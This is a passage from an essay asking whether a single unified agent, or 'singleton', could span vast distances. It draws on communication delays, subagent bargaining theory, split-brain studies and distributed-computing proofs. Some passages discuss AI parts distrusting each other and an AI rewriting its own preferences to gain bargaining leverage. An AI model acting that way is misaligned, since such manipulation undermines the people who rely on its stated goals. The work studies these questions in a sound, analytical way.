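A hierarchy also helps with delay. Sandberg conjectured that a mind could be much larger without losing its unity at the top if fast lower levels did most of the work and slower higher levels stepped in when necessary. In the blog post, he describes regions that stay synchronised internally and exchange messages with one another more slowly. The universe might seem to move at a convenient speed to a civilisation built this way, while everything outside might look frozen to its individual members.

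If an agent were spread across a galaxy, its parts on one planet might pool their information several times a second, those in one planetary system every day, those around neighbouring stars every few decades, and those in the whole galaxy once every 200,000 years. The parts on a planet threatened by an asteroid would deal with it alone, but a decision about how much of the galaxy's fuel to save for the distant future could wait until all the parts had pooled their information.

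To say this is to concede most of the 2021 argument. No part would ever have an up-to-date picture of the whole. The highest level's information about the far side of the galaxy would be tens of thousands of years old, and local parts would sometimes do things that the whole would have forbidden if it had known in time.

However, all the parts could still have the same values. If every part starts with the same function *U* for ranking outcomes, and *U* never changes, the parts don't need to exchange messages to keep it the same. Parts that see different evidence will choose different actions in pursuit of the same end, but high unity, as defined earlier, allows for this kind of ignorance. Delay does more harm to the common plan. As distances grow, the plan has to leave more to local judgement, and the centre can revise it only slowly.

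Human empires have lasted despite longer communication delays than those of the solar system. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, and for much of that time a letter from Manila could take a year or more to reach Madrid. When royal orders didn't suit local conditions, Spanish officials in the colonies would reply, "I obey but do not comply." A radio signal takes about eight hours to reach Neptune and return. But a governor on Neptune who thought a million times faster than we do would experience those eight hours as about 900 years, so he would need to be more loyal than a Spanish governor.

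Delay also slows the singleton's response when values do change. In the earlier example, altered parts that nobody removed became the majority after about 2,800 generations. If a generation lasts a year, help from more than 1,400 light years away would arrive too late, even if somebody raised the alarm on the first day and both the alarm and the help travelled at the speed of light. The singleton would therefore have to station its police close to the parts they inspect, and somebody would have to inspect the police too.

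### The part that comes back

*An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems* uses a thought experiment to show how hard it might be to put such a mind back together. An AI called A sends a part of itself, B, on a mission to a distant part of the universe. By the time B arrives, A may have made important updates that B knows nothing about, so the two may no longer have one purpose. When B comes home, each might suspect the other of plotting against it and decide not to share anything that bears on its own security. The paper raises the question of whether they would then still be one system.

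Suspicion of this kind can arise even if neither of them has changed. Suppose A would gain 5 units of value by giving B full access if B is loyal, and lose 1,000 if B is not. If A thinks there is a 1% chance that B's goals have changed, the expected result of giving access is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −5. A should refuse, even though B is almost certainly loyal. It should agree only if it is more than about 99.5% sure that B is loyal.

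This need not make them enemies. If B is loyal, it wants what A wants, so it will agree to be inspected. It will also want to inspect A, which has had just as long to change. If each can reliably examine the other's memory and goals, they can merge again after a delay. If neither has a test it trusts, they will have to stay apart and deal with each other cautiously, as two agents, even though their goals are still the same.

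## What do these arguments assume about how a singleton is built?

A and B can come into conflict only if each decides for itself whom to trust, and not every singleton would have parts that do this. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how a singleton is organized internally. His examples fit at least four designs, which need different kinds of communication and have different weaknesses.

In a world dictatorship, a commander gives orders to delegates who have interests of their own. The delegates may lie in their reports, so the commander also needs an independent way to check them. Kolt (2026), who applies the law of agency to AI agents, warns that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might fail with delegates that act at unprecedented speed and make decisions nobody can interpret.

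A singleton could instead consist of many copies that share one goal. Bostrom's closest example is a set of cultures that have all arrived at the same values. Copies need to tell one another what they have seen and what they plan to do, but they don't need to negotiate.

A federation consists of sub-agents with different goals that bargain over what to do together, like the parties in a world republic. They exchange offers, promises, and evidence that they are all keeping their promises.

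A guardian, such as Bostrom's near-invisible machine, enforces a few background rules and otherwise lets the population do as it likes. It needs information about threats and very little else.

| Design | What the parts must communicate | How fast | Which objections apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander with delegates | Orders, reports, and checks on the reports | As fast as local conditions change, unless delegates may use their own judgement | Faction, delay and goal change |
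| Copies with one goal | Evidence and changes of plan | In time for each joint decision | Delay, which loosens the common plan, and goal change; faction only if each copy puts itself first |
| Federation | Offers, promises, and proof of performance | Soon enough that cheating doesn't pay | Faction and delay; goal change if it upsets the bargain |
| Guardian | The rules, and alarms when somebody breaks them | Before an offender outgrows the nearest police | Delay of the alarm; faction and goal change inside the guardian itself |

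### The critics' singleton is usually a commander

The 2010 argument about distant sub-agents and Palladium's argument about armies and spy agencies both describe delegates who can gain something for themselves at the expense of the whole. This is a reasonable assumption, since empires have had such delegates. All three objections apply in full to a singleton built this way. The 2021 essay on delay is a partial exception because its point about information holds for any design, but the parts it describes as keeping security information from one another are also looking after themselves.

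To extend the case to copies, an objector has to add a claim about goals. It might be that nobody can build an agent that doesn't favour itself, that agents' goals change as they learn, or that copying errors build up faster than inspectors can remove them. Any of these could be true, but none follows from the speed of light or the history of empires. Delay alone does weaken the common plan, so an objector could also argue that widely scattered copies are too loosely coordinated to count as one agent. Whether they count as one is partly a matter of perspective. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests in *AGIs as collectives* (2020) that it might be useful to treat a large group of cooperating AIs as a single one, and that on a large enough scale we could arguably see humanity the same way.

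The guardian meets Bostrom's definition and survives most of the objections, but it is only a weak singleton. Its inhabitants can form factions and change their values every century without harming it, as long as none of them becomes able to overthrow it. Bostrom thinks a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to guard against all of them going wrong at once.

Delay still limits a guardian, though not very severely. If a rebel starts with a thousandth of the strength of the police nearby and doubles its strength every year, it will match them in about ten years. If the alarm and the reinforcements both travel at nearly the speed of light, help can arrive in time from almost five light years away. The police themselves could be delegates, copies or a federation, so a critic can raise the same objections about them, but they are a much smaller body than a whole civilisation.

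### A committee that can't be exploited

A federation seems the design furthest from a strong singleton because its members want different things, but it is less clear whether it would stay that way.

Economists usually describe an agent by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and assume that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. A common defence of this assumption is that an agent without a utility function can be exploited. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep paying a little to swap each option for one they prefer, until they run out of money.

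John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, described an exception in *Why Subagents?* (2019). A committee of two, each with a veto, has to order a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. They will agree to add either topping to a plain pizza, and then to add the other. But if they have a pizza with only one topping, they won't swap that topping for the other.

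The committee's preferences are incomplete, meaning it can't rank some options against each other. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap either option for the other. No series of swaps can take the committee back to where it started, because no swap leaves a member worse off.

Wentworth also showed the converse, that any agent with finitely many options and no circular preferences behaves exactly like some veto committee. The smallest number of members such a committee needs is called the order dimension of the preferences, and in the pizza example it is two. His main real-world example is a market. Two markets with identical prices may go on to hold different goods because wealth is distributed differently among their traders, who will never vote to redistribute it. So a market's choices depend on its history as well as on the options available.

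A federation could therefore last a very long time without wasting resources by going in circles or ever acquiring a single set of goals. But it might not get much done. From 1652, a single deputy could break up a session of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament and void everything it had passed. Foreign governments paid deputies to do this, and in 1795 the country's neighbours divided up what was left of it. A singleton has no neighbours, so paralysis might do it less harm.

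### How the committee turns into one agent

Wentworth later changed his mind. A fellow researcher, Nate Soares, persuaded him that the members of such a committee would do better to make a deal in advance, and Wentworth and David Lorell worked out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In their example, David and John again share a pizza, and they value the toppings like this:

| Topping | David | John |
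|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to replace their pizza, and each can veto any offer. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits the pair. If toppings they can't rank as a pair counted as equally good, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

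Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. Each concession hurts the one who makes it, but together the concessions move the pair from mushroom towards pepperoni, which both of them want.

To put numbers on this, suppose that they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. (If it is the one they already have, nothing changes.) Their chances of ending up with each pizza, and the average value to each of them, are then as follows:

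| Agreement | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 10.4% | 16.8% | 23.2% | 48.8% | 3.024 | 3.024 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0.8% | 5.6% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 48.8% | 3.056 | 3.104 |
| John does; David does with probability 7/9 | 0.8% | 5.6% | 16.8% | 28.0% | 48.8% | 3.072 | 3.072 |

The simple contract helps both, but it helps John more, because anchovy has become rarer. With other odds, it could leave David worse off than no contract. Wentworth and Lorell propose that John and David draw lots once, when they sign, to decide who gives up his veto, with the probabilities chosen so that anchovy comes up exactly as often as it did without a contract. In this case, David gives up his veto with probability 7/9. The only change is then that 4.8 percentage points move from mushroom to pepperoni, and John and David each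 gain 0.048.

Whatever the result of the draw, a single utility function now describes the pair's preferences. If David has given way, they rank the toppings in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Otherwise, anchovy and pepperoni tie for second.

The general argument has the same form. Suppose that a committee prefers B to A but can't rank C against either of them. With the right lottery over its vetoes, it can shift some probability from A to B without changing the probability of C. Its members have a reason to keep making such deals until no gaps of this kind remain in the committee's preferences, and a committee without such gaps behaves as if it were maximizing one utility function.

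### What the contract depends on

Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several weak points. David and John have to agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find odds that suit them both (though people who disagree about probabilities can also bet). In the simple model, they think about the future when they sign the contract but consider only the present when they trade. If they learned something new about the offers, they would want to revise the deal, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. The argument also assumes that the bargaining doesn't break down.

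It can break down because the members have a reason to lie about how much they care. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and either might value the item more, no voluntary scheme can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. If both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, the best scheme lets them trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least 25 higher than the seller's, which loses about 16% of the possible gains.

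Real markets also fit the argument poorly, since most economists think markets don't behave like a single agent. If contracts could make them do so at a profit to everybody, somebody should be earning a fee for arranging those contracts. Wentworth and Lorell jokingly ask economists why they haven't already become rich this way. A likely answer is that the contracts cost more to write and enforce than they bring in, given that David and John gain less than 2% from theirs.

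Elliott Thornley is a philosopher who wants to use incomplete preferences to build machines that don't resist being switched off. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, he objected that the committee doesn't need a contract if it looks ahead. His "Caprice Rule" rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. The committee may choose freely among the rest.

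Suppose David and John have mushroom and know that someone will offer them anchovy and then pepperoni. Both would rather end with pepperoni than with mushroom, so the rule forbids them to keep mushroom. They may end with anchovy or pepperoni without ranking the two. Wentworth replied that agents usually don't know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that they can apply the rule to the probabilities.

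He seems to be right about a single agent with gaps in its preferences. But in a federation, John takes a risk by allowing the first trade, because he likes anchovy less than mushroom. Once they have anchovy, the rule lets them stop there, and David would be happy to. So John will want a contract beforehand in which David promises not to stop there.

### Promises without a court

David would rather keep the anchovy, so he has an incentive to break his promise when the time comes to fulfill it. Ordinary contracts rely on courts to prevent this. A singleton has no higher authority, so its members must enforce their agreements themselves, either by setting up a guardian or by punishing one another.

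Punishment works less well over long distances. Suppose that a member gains *g* a year by cheating until the others' response reaches it *L* years later. From then on, it loses the *b* a year that it used to get from cooperation. If it values each year δ times as much as the year before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

δ^*L* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *b*).

If *g* equals *b* and the member discounts the future by 1% a year, the response has to arrive within 69 years. The news has to travel out and the response has to travel back, so the partners can be at most about 34 light years apart. At 0.1% a year, they can be about ten times further apart. A member that cared equally about all future years would never cheat, however long the delay. So an objector who cites distance must also argue that the members would be impatient or could hide their cheating.

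Machines may have ways to bind themselves that people lack. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, suggests that an AI might commit credibly by deploying sub-agents bound to instructions that others can audit. Tim Freeman suggested a more drastic method, in which two machines build a successor together, each watching the work, and then hand over everything they own. Ngo objects that a joint successor is only useful if the parties' goals are explicit enough to combine, which the goals of an uninterpretable neural network are not. The method also rewards machines for manipulating their own preferences before they bargain. A machine could rewrite itself so that it really would be furious with less than half of the resources being divided, and then prove this to its partner.

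Under the contract, David still wants anchovy, and the federation acts like one agent only while something makes him keep his word. It therefore falls short of the unity that a strong singleton requires. A joint successor, by contrast, has a single goal and could make as many copies of itself as it liked. A federation that built one would become the design with many copies, so anyone who says that federations can never become strong singletons has to explain why their members would refuse to build one.

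### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, thinks we lack the mathematics to answer such questions. Game theory mostly describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two firms or two states. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022) calls these relations "horizontal" and proposes to study "vertical" ones, between a composite agent and its parts.

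Kulveit's *Hierarchical agency* (2024) uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, by which a group counts as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict its behaviour. Companies and their employees pass this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre doesn't. By this test, agents whose parts choose for themselves are common, which counts against the view that a strong singleton is a contradiction in terms. But employees have many goals that their company doesn't share, so a company is not a strong singleton on a small scale.

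Kulveit wants a theory with three properties. It should describe the whole and its parts with the same kind of mathematical object, so that the same rules apply at every level. Those objects should represent something like goals and beliefs. And the theory should describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases in which the whole gains agency while its parts lose it. Wentworth and Lorell's model does fairly well on the first two, since it combines utility maximizers into another utility maximizer. But every contract in the model benefits everybody, so it can't describe a federation that gradually takes over its members.

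Nobody has such a theory yet. Kulveit sees some promise in active inference, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and acts to make some of those predictions come true. In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he compared the theory's unfinished state to that of quantum mechanics in the 1920s.

Ngo thinks a theory of agency has to model how an agent's goals compete and bargain, because one goal often stops the agent from achieving another. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he treats goals as sub-agents that try to preserve themselves. He has since argued that these sub-agents would often be unwise to merge into one utility maximizer. For example, suppose that Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and that they create an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has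 the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets it, so the smallest bribe will sway it.

They could toss a coin for the larger weight, which is fair beforehand, but the loser would then want to back out. The example is also a special case, because equal weights can give an even split if each slice matters less to them than the one before. If their utilities are the square roots of their shares, weights of 60% and 40% give Alice about 69% of the cake. Ngo worries more generally that bargainers can't foresee every decision the merged agent will face, and can't trust it to respect their interests when something new comes up.

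He expects them to agree on procedures instead, and to prefer procedures where each member does best by following them honestly. The best-known example is "I cut, you choose". Others are votes, auctions, and giving each member sole charge of one kind of decision. A federation run this way might never become a single agent with a single ranking, and its members might prefer that. By March 2026, Ngo was supervising research on related problems, including a project that treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game, with interests that only partly coincide.

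Ngo offers what he calls a speculative account of what would make such agreements binding without outside enforcement. An agent that breaks its past self's promises has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now, so many agents might settle on keeping their past selves' promises. One of his examples of a coalition is the United States, which began as an agreement between states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since. But when eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, it took a four-year war to keep them in.

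## Does a single mind depend on communication in the same way?

States and coalitions look like many agents, while a person looks like one. In an online discussion about colonising other galaxies, one participant argued that the difference lies mostly in how we imagine a system. In human civilisation, there is much more communication within minds than between them, but this pattern is an accident of evolution and may not last. The parts of a future civilisation will communicate imperfectly, as the parts of a human mind already do.

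The other participant thought this was a good point and tried to save the idea of a singleton by defining it by its results: a singleton rules the future to the extent that nothing pushes the future towards outcomes nobody wants. The two had been discussing one such outcome, in which rival colonisers burn most of the universe's resources as rocket fuel because each wants to arrive first. The essayist Scott Alexander calls such forces Moloch, and Technically Exists' *Outlining the opposite of a singleton* (2018) starts from the same idea. In a Moloch-like competition, those who sacrifice some other value for an advantage prosper and the rest die out, until relative positions are about the same as before but everyone is worse off.

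A definition by results can be applied without looking inside the system, but it gives odd results. A world dictator who wastes half of every harvest out of stupidity would not count as a singleton, although nobody can challenge him and he easily meets Bostrom's definition. Two independent empires that happened never to interfere with each other would count as one singleton. The definition is useful for judging whether a world is well coordinated, but not whether one agent is doing the coordinating.

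### An argument that proves too much

The remark about human minds leads to a short argument against anyone who thinks that poor communication rules out a singleton:

1. If imperfect communication between its parts were enough to stop a system from being a single agent, no system with imperfect communication would be a single agent.
2. The parts of a human brain communicate imperfectly.
3. A person is a single agent.
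4. So imperfect communication is not enough to stop a system from being a single agent.

The argument is valid and its second premise is hardly in doubt, but a critic could reject the third. Somebody who sets an alarm for six and then switches it off at six doesn't look very unified, and most people probably fall short of the unity a strong singleton requires. Still, a world-spanning agent only as unified as a person would matter a great deal.

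The conclusion is also modest. Every bridge sags a little and is still a bridge, but it doesn't follow that engineers could build one across the Atlantic. A critic could similarly argue that brains can function despite imperfect communication because it is nearly perfect, and that communication would be far worse in a singleton spread over many planets.

I think this is the best reply, but it needs a threshold. The critic has to say how much communication one agent requires, and then show that a singleton would have less. A reasonable candidate depends on what the parts must decide together. Suppose that a part needs *B* bits of information from elsewhere before a deadline *t*, that the link carries *C* bits per second, and that a signal takes *L* seconds to arrive. The part gets the information in time if

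*L* + *B*/*C* ≤ *t*.

(The limit on an agent's radius in the section on delay is a special case, in which the messages are very short but have to travel both ways.)

A mind could miss its deadlines because of latency alone. A commenter on the LessWrong post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* thought that a mind might have its hardware spread between Earth and Jupiter's moons, but that a consciousness probably could not. Some theories hold that consciousness is essentially serial, so each step would have to wait for the one before. At the very least, such a consciousness could not pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. A human judge would certainly notice the pauses, because a signal to Jupiter takes between 33 and 54 minutes. A judge who thought as slowly as the machine would not notice them, so the threshold has to include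 the deadline.

### Two hundred million fibres

The corpus callosum, a band of about 200 million nerve fibres, is the main connection between the two hemispheres of the human brain. Most sensory pathways cross from one side to the other, so what a person sees on the left goes to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. The callosum then brings the two halves of the picture together, as Westerhausen (2022) explains in *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*.

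Signals between the brain's hemispheres arrive with a noticeable delay. The neuroscientist James Ringo and colleagues estimated in 1994 that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to cross an average fibre. They suggested that this is why the hemispheres specialise. If a task needs many rapid exchanges, 25 milliseconds each way is too slow, so it works better to keep the whole task in one hemisphere. Some of the fibres are much faster. When people press a button in response to a flash of light, they are only about 4 milliseconds slower if one hemisphere processes the flash and the other controls the hand.

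People who talk to each other exchange information far more slowly than the two hemispheres of a brain. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits per second in all of them, because languages with less information per syllable are spoken faster. Nobody has measured the capacity of the corpus callosum, which connects the hemispheres, but if each fibre carried only one bit per second, the total would be 200 million bits per second, about five million times the rate of speech. Even if 99.9% of those bits were redundant, the rate would still be about five thousand times that of speech.

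These figures seem to support the critic, since the parts of a brain are far better connected than the members of any organisation. But a long-distance link can still carry a lot of data. In December 2023, a NASA spacecraft about 31 million kilometres away sent a video to Earth by laser at 267 million bits per second, which is more than my guess for the corpus callosum. The video took over a hundred seconds to arrive. The rate also falls as the distance grows, although larger transmitters and receivers can partly offset this.

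The important quantity is how much information the parts can exchange before a deadline. Suppose somebody has 0.2 seconds to catch a falling cup. Two people could exchange at most eight bits of speech in that time, while the two hemispheres of a brain could exchange about 35 million bits after an initial delay of 25 milliseconds. Now suppose two parts of a singleton are ten light years apart, have a link that carries only a million bits per second, and must decide something within a century. The first signal takes ten years to arrive, which leaves 90 years for one part to receive nearly three quadrillion bits from the other. That is about 80 million times as much as the hemispheres could exchange in time to catch the cup.

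So if the critic's threshold is about information per decision, a slow singleton could be well above the level of a brain, but it would fall below that level whenever its parts had to decide quickly.

### When surgeons cut the connection

Since the 1940s, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum of some people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing these "split-brain" patients in California in 1962, starting with one man and eventually reaching about ten people. While the patient looked straight ahead, they briefly showed a picture or word on one side, so that it reached only one hemisphere. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak.

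When the picture appeared on the right, patients named it easily. When it appeared on the left, they usually said they had seen nothing, but their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out the correct object. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. When he talked about the drawing, he showed no sign of knowing why he had made it. In another experiment, only his right hemisphere saw a number. He guessed aloud what it was, and his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right.

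After the surgery, the patients behave normally outside the laboratory and report that they feel the same as before. Some test results also don't fit the natural conclusion, which most textbooks long accepted, that the surgery made two minds. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) studied two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. As the classic account predicts, neither could compare pictures on the left with pictures on the right. But both could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, where it was and often what it was, whether they answered aloud or with either hand.

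Experts disagree about what kept the answers unified. Deeper parts of the brain still connect the hemispheres after the operation. Each hemisphere may also have some control over the arm on its own side. Or one hemisphere may give the other hints, for example through tiny movements of the eyes or face. This is called cross-cueing, and it would let two minds pass for one. In their review, de Haan and colleagues say the patients could be two agents who synchronise what they do, or one agent whose experience resembles a film with the sound out of sync. These researchers come from both sides of the dispute, and they agree that there isn't yet enough evidence to tell which is right.

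Later work has not settled the question. *Visual integration across fixation* reports two experiments on one patient, who could no longer combine the two halves of the visual field automatically but could still do so deliberately. The authors conclude that the conscious mind remains whole, but deliberate comparison may also give two minds more time to cue each other. *Hemispheric disparity theory* presents the puzzle as three claims that can't all be true: a person has one mind, produced by one integrated brain; splitting the brain produces two separate experiences; and split-brain patients' experience is mostly unified. The paper rejects the first claim and argues that the unity is only apparent, even in people with an intact brain.

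For singletons, the number of agents in a split-brain patient matters more than the number of experiences. The evidence about agents is also clearer, because the hemispheres rarely work against each other. In the weeks after surgery, some patients might undo buttons with one hand that the other had just done up, but this usually faded. Cutting the 200 million fibres between the hemispheres divided what patients could perceive without giving them two sets of goals.

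That is some evidence against the view that parts with different information soon want different things. It is not very strong evidence about distant parts of a singleton, because the two hemispheres still share a bloodstream, a brainstem and a stomach, so one can't be fed without the other.

### How much connection is enough?

If one agent needs a certain amount of communication, a partial cut should help to locate the threshold. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compares BT, a man whose surgeon left about a centimetre of the corpus callosum intact at the back, with three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut. When a fully disconnected patient's right hemisphere sees "hot" and the left sees "dog", the patient says "dog" and draws a fire with the left hand, but never reports a hot dog.

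The patients had to count fingers at the edge of their vision, feel where somebody had touched them, name objects by touch, copy patterns with blocks, and make hand gestures on command. Each task had a version that one hemisphere could do alone and a version that needed both. The researchers could not complete the finger test with one of the fully cut patients. Fibres at the back of the corpus callosum mainly serve vision, so the researchers expected BT to pass the visual test and fail the rest. He passed all the tests, while the other three showed the usual signs of disconnection.

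Which part survives clearly matters. According to *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, patients who lose the back of the corpus callosum suffer from disconnection, while in those who lose only part of the front, disconnection can be found only with specific tests. If BT kept about an eighth of his fibres, he had some 25 million left. All four patients also kept the anterior commissure, a smaller connection near the front of the brain with around 3 million fibres. A threshold doesn't necessarily lie between these numbers, because the two bundles connect different regions, and which regions are connected may matter more than how many fibres connect them.

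BT's longer recovery is another possible explanation. He had almost six years before his first test, while the others had between six months and just under three years. His brain may have learned to send touch and language through fibres that used to carry vision. Some of the tests were also very short, with only five objects to name with each hand. A patient who could recognise half of them would usually score too low to be told apart from one who was guessing. The fully cut patients may therefore have had more communication left than the tests could show.

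Even with these doubts, BT's case counts against the view that any large loss of communication breaks up an agent, because he lost most of the connection but showed no loss of unity in the tests.

Two people can remain distinct even when their brains are physically connected. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, with a bridge of tissue between their brains. Each can reportedly sense some of what the other sees and feels, but they have different tastes and sometimes argue.

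### Measuring unity

If unity comes in degrees, it would help to be able to measure it. David Krakauer and colleagues (2020) proposed a way in *The information theory of individuality*, which *An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems* draws on. They define individuals as collections of parts that carry information from their own past into their future. We can predict a lot about an organism's state tomorrow from its state today, but very little about a random handful of air, because the molecules will soon be somewhere else.

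A simple example shows how the number of individuals can be a matter of degree. Two boxes each contain a coin, placed heads or tails up at random. Every minute, a machine swaps the coins with probability *k*, without turning them over. If we look into one box now, how much do we learn about which side will be up in that box in a minute?

If the machine never swaps the coins, looking into one box tells us its future exactly, which is one bit. If it always swaps them, looking into one box tells us nothing about that box's future, but looking into both still lets us predict both. In general, one box gives us 1 − *H*(*k*/2) bits about its own future, and the pair gives us 2 − *H*(*k*)/2 bits about the pair's future, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event with probability *p* happens.

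| Chance of a swap | Each box about itself | Two boxes taken separately | The pair as a whole | Gained by treating them as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 1.43 | 1.77 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first row describes two individuals and the last row describes one. Nothing special happens in between. (Krakauer and colleagues use a more elaborate measure, which also separates what a system carries forward by itself from what its surroundings contribute.)

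The answer also depends on how often we look. With a 10% chance of a swap each minute, the gain over one minute is 0.34 bits. After an hour, the coins are about as likely to have changed places as not, so the gain rises to 1.12 bits. The boxes are therefore closer to being one individual over an hour than over a minute, just as a scattered mind is closer to being one agent when it decides slowly.

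But a critic can't use a measure like this to determine where one agent becomes two, because it has no threshold. It also doesn't account for goals. Two boxers would score highly because each one's next move depends on what the other has just done, yet nobody would call them a single agent.

### Committees in the head

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, treats the mind as a collection of sub-agents in his essay series *Multiagent Models of Mind*, begun in 2019. He draws on global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run at once outside awareness and compete for a single shared workspace. The winning process sends its message to all the others, while information in the losing processes stays within them. A person may therefore feel uneasy about a job offer because one process has detected something that never reached the rest.

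The workspace must carry far less information than the systems around it. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimate that our senses take in about a billion bits per second, while everything we decide and do, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, amounts to only about ten. If that is right, a person acts as one agent even though the parts of the brain share very little of their information. Split-brain patients suggest that perceiving a scene as a whole may need a high-bandwidth connection, but following one plan may need far less. A strong singleton has to follow one plan, but it doesn't need that kind of unified perception.

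Sub-agents with little bandwidth could also pool what they know through something like an internal prediction market. They would bet on which action will turn out well or on what the system will observe in the next five seconds, and those with a good record would gain influence. The price of a bet is a single number, but it can reflect a lot of evidence that the sub-agents don't have to send to each other. A sub-agent that noticed a contradiction between two prices could profit by correcting it, so the market would tend to make the whole system more consistent. According to some theories, the brain may do something similar. The system would still be made up of sub-agents, though, and the market would only work if they couldn't profit by changing the outcomes they bet on.

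Some AI systems seem to contain a committee too. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that in models such as DeepSeek-R1, this text often resembles a debate in which different points of view question and correct one another, and calls this a "society of thought". The habit grew when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers, without training them to debate. The models did better on hard problems when researchers encouraged it.

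They take it as a reason to expect that advanced AI will resemble a city more than a single giant mind, and they warn against policies that aim to prevent a "monolithic" intelligence that may never exist. The finding seems to me at least as good a reason to expect the opposite. All the voices in such a debate come from one trained network and can read everything the others have written, and at the end the model gives one answer. Even if that counts as a society, it can still act as one agent. Their case is better for billions of separate AI systems working with billions of people, since those would have different owners and different goals.

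## What do proofs about distributed computers rule out?

Unlike the voices in a reasoning model, computers in different cities can't all read the same text. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have proved several theorems about what separated machines cannot do together. These theorems come closer than any other results to showing that a strong singleton is impossible. They apply even to very intelligent parts that share every goal, because they depend only on what each part can know and when. But each theorem makes assumptions about messages and failures, and engineers routinely get around most of these limits.

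### The last messenger

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If both attack at the same time they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and they can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless certain that the other will too.

General A sends a messenger to General B to propose an attack at dawn. A can't count on B until he knows that the message arrived, so B sends a reply. But B knows that A is waiting for the reply, so B needs to know that it arrived, and A has to confirm that he received it.

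No number of messages is enough. To prove this, suppose that some procedure works after a certain number of deliveries, and consider the last one. Its sender doesn't know whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. Since the procedure never lets one general attack alone, the other must also attack whether or not he receives the message. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on until none are left. B would then have to attack without ever having heard of the plan, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

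The easiest assumption to drop is that the generals insist on certainty. Suppose A sends ten messengers, each with an independent 90% chance of getting through. A attacks at dawn whether or not any arrive, and B attacks if at least one does. A then attacks alone only if all ten fail, which has a one in ten billion chance.

A singleton meant to last indefinitely would take this risk repeatedly, so the risk per action has to shrink fast enough to keep the total small, as with the defecting colonies. If the singleton sends enough messengers to divide the risk of its *n*th joint action by *n*², the chance of any failure stays below two in ten billion, and the millionth action needs only 22 messengers. This assumes that messengers fail independently, but one solar storm might stop them all.

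### Knowing that the others know

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) traced the generals' trouble to a lack of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

A puzzle about muddy children illustrates the idea. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that somebody is muddy, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows it, because her own forehead might be clean, in which case he would see no mud. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice now realises that Bob would have said yes if her forehead were clean, so she must be muddy, and Bob works out the same about himself. Their father told them only what they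 both already knew, but neither could have worked out the answer without his announcement.

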